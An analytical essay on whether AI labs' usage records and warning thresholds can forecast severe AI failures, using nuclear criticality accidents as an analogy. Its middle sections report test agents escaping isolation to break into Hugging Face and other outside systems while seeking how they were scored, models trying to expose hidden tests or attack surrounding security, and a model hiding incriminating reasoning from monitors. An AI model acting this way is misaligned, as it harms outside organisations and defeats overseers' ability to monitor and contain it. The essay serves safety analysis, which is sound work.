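Anthropic's August report gives four reasons for thinking it very unlikely that a model could have a severe and general tendency to act against its developer's wishes without anyone having noticed. One is the company's experience with earlier models. If developers train each model in much the same way as the last, and millions of people have used the earlier ones without uncovering such a tendency, a new model is unlikely to have it. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 makes the same argument, and in February the company devoted an appendix to that model's continuity with past models.

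In an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the risks of AI arise mainly when people put it to use, and that society does this slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. Self-driving cars improved through a loop in which better technology allowed driving in harder conditions, which produced better data. This took over two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last. Narayanan and Kapoor also give examples of faults that testing missed and that appeared only in use. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. An early Microsoft chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, and its developers had not expected conversations to run beyond a few turns.

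The argument is that people have used AI in a very wide range of situations, including deliberate attempts at misuse, and that developers have expanded its use in steps. Each step has exposed faults, which have mostly been small enough to fix. The record of use therefore resembles a critical experiment more than a process plant, because developers have made measured increases and checked the result each time.

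That argument is good evidence about systems like those people have already used. If a chatbot has answered a billion questions without a catastrophe, the rule of three puts the risk per question at no more than about three in a billion, as long as the questions and the chatbot stay the same. The general method of building these models has stayed fairly constant, which supports Anthropic's point, but other things have changed a great deal.

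| What has grown | Earlier | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, by METR's estimates | 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023 | At least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview |
| OpenAI's rating of its models' cyber ability | Below High until February 2026 | Critical from September |
| Independence | Chatbots that answered one message at a time | Agents that work for long periods and use software tools |

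An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. In late September 2026, OpenAI added a description of always-on agents built on Astra to the model's safety document. The record for such agents covers only months. A billion answered questions provide little evidence about an agent that works overnight with access to a company's network, much as JCO's campaigns with a narrow column provided little evidence about mixing the same solution in a wide tank.

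Continuity between models helps only if the differences that matter are small. Anthropic acknowledges in its list of limitations that abilities might change suddenly with scale, so these differences may not be small. Its description of the risk has also changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, repeats an earlier assessment that a similar model posed "very low" alignment risk, meaning the risk from a model acting against its developer's intentions. The September card for Opus 5.5 describes the risk of catastrophic harm from such behaviour as "low".

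Records of use can show the rate of smaller failures, which is more informative than a count of zero disasters because it can rise or fall long before a disaster happens. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of a coding agent and had its monitors flag serious misbehaviour. Astra received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra is also better at keeping incriminating material out of its reasoning, so the count could have halved either because it misbehaved half as often or because the monitors missed half of its misbehaviour. Better behaviour is the likelier explanation because the monitors check actions as well as reasoning, but the count alone can't confirm it.

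### Agents that got out of their tests

In July 2026, agents taking an OpenAI test of cyber ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed at the end of the same month that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April, the Anadolu Agency reported.

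OpenAI states that Astra, the first model it rated Critical, was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI models below the Critical threshold had therefore already been able to break into a real company and harm it. This doesn't mean that the threshold was in the wrong place, because it was meant to prevent far greater harm.

A clean record arguably failed to predict these incidents. Nothing in the ordinary use of chatbots suggested that hundreds of agents would join an attack. The public record was also incomplete. An Anthropic model had broken into an outside system as early as April, but the company did not disclose it until the end of July. An outsider counting incidents in June would have missed it, just as the 1989 list of criticality accidents missed the Soviet ones. The incidents also happened during testing, so a record of ordinary use would leave them out, as the American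 plants' 13 clean years left out the laboratories' accidents. During testing, agents ran without some of the safeguards that protect ordinary users. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes its safeguards for released products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the risks come mainly from use rather than development. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks didn't protect Hugging Face, because no customer was involved. Their claim is about where most risk lies, so a few limited incidents don't refute it. But the incidents do show that limits on use don't cover development, where the most capable models run first.

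The incidents can also be read as a kind of warning that a nuclear threshold doesn't give. The tank at Los Alamos caused no minor injuries before it killed its operator in 1958, whereas AI agents broke rules in small ways first. METR's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June, about two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, included attempts by the model to reveal the hidden tests that would judge its work. The agents in July were apparently after the same kind of information, with much more serious results. Someone who had asked in June what would happen if a model cheated this way with stronger cyber skills and a gap in its isolation could have foreseen the general form of the July incident.

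The second reading seems better for this kind of failure, because tests revealed the tendency before it did damage. People also acted on the warning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra made stronger safeguards urgent. The company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back a larger run until 28 August. It also built a test from the incident, in which a model given a very hard or impossible task could attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the company added test scenarios modelled on real incidents, though it notes that the tests still have limits.

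It is less certain that the next failure will also give a warning. The early signs in June were visible because the model left evidence of what it was doing. OpenAI's results with Astra suggest that newer models can leave less evidence when instructed to, and may one day do so without instruction. A test based on July's incident may also lead developers to remove only that behaviour, much as the Novosibirsk staff cleaned only the vessel where they had found uranium.

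### What an inverse-multiplication plot for AI would need

A 1/M plot works because 1/M is known to fall to zero at the critical state. An AI equivalent would need a quantity that people can measure safely well before the threshold, and a reason to expect that quantity to become infinite or fall to zero at the threshold and nowhere else.

METR's time horizon seems a natural candidate because it has been growing so quickly. Suppose a model's horizon doubles every four months, and someone plots its inverse and extends a line through the last two points to zero, as a critical-experiment crew would. The table compares this with an invented case in which the horizon actually becomes infinite at month 20.

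| Month | Horizon if it doubles every four months (hours) | Predicted date of infinity | Horizon if it becomes infinite at month 20 (hours) | Predicted date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | 1 | |
| 4 | 2 | Month 8 | 1.25 | Month 20 |
| 8 | 4 | Month 12 | 1.67 | Month 20 |
| 12 | 8 | Month 16 | 2.5 | Month 20 |
| 16 | 16 | Month 20 | 5 | Month 20 |

If the horizon doubles steadily, the plot always predicts a threshold four months away, whereas the predicted date stays fixed if the threshold is real. Plotting the predicted date over time could distinguish rapid steady growth from growth toward an infinite horizon at a fixed date, provided that the measurements were accurate enough. But METR's suite runs out of tasks at about 16 hours, where accurate measurements would matter most. Even an infinite horizon would mean only that a model could finish tasks of any length, and would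 not show whether people could still control it.

Research speed-up is a better candidate for measuring distance to the acceleration threshold. In Cunningham's model, feedback of strength L eventually speeds up progress by a factor of 1/(1 − L). The inverse of the speed-up is therefore 1 − L, which falls to zero at the threshold, as 1/M does at criticality.

| Speed-up from AI | Inverse | Loop strength L |
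|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 times | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 times | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 times | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the model is right, Anthropic's test of a sustained doubling attributable to AI corresponds to a loop strength of 0.5, halfway to the threshold. That would be a sensible warning line, since a laboratory would cross it well before progress became self-sustaining. It is also one of the few published lines that economic theory connects to a real change in behaviour, though Anthropic did not derive it from this formula.

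Measuring the speed-up is much harder than counting neutrons. A crew takes a baseline count before adding any uranium, but AI developers have no equivalent because they can't observe how fast research would now be going without AI. Cunningham and colleagues relied on engineers' reports of a fourfold gain in productivity, while Anthropic sees no sustained doubling in the overall pace. These are different quantities, and the choice of figure matters because a twofold speed-up implies a loop strength of 0.5 and a fourfold one implies 0.75.

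The speed-up also takes time to settle, just as a neutron count reads low if a crew takes it before the delayed neutrons have built up. Suppose the loop strength is 0.9 and each round of improvement takes three months to reach the next system. After a year, progress would be about 4.1 times as fast as without AI, though it would eventually be ten times as fast. A developer who took 4.1 as the final value would calculate a loop strength of 0.76. With new models arriving every few months, the speed-up might never settle.

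Anterola and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't require estimating the loop. An auditor would measure the usual trend in AI progress and check whether a new model breaks it. They argue that this would cover what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each mean by automated AI research, and that outsiders could check it more easily than a company's internal survey. The weakness is that the rule triggers only after progress has sped up. If the auditor recalculated the usual trend every year, gradual acceleration would become part of the baseline and never trigger the rule, so the auditor would have to fix the baseline in advance.

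None of these measurements addresses the safeguard threshold. The most relevant published measurement is how often monitors catch a model that testers have told to evade them. This share has a known minimum of zero, and developers can measure it for each new model without waiting for an accident. OpenAI's findings on Astra are early measurements of this kind, and they got worse. But the share could stay high for years and then drop suddenly when a model uses a new hiding technique, and no theory links it to the point where control fails. Like tests of ability, this test is also hard to trust because it depends on the model trying its hardest when told to.
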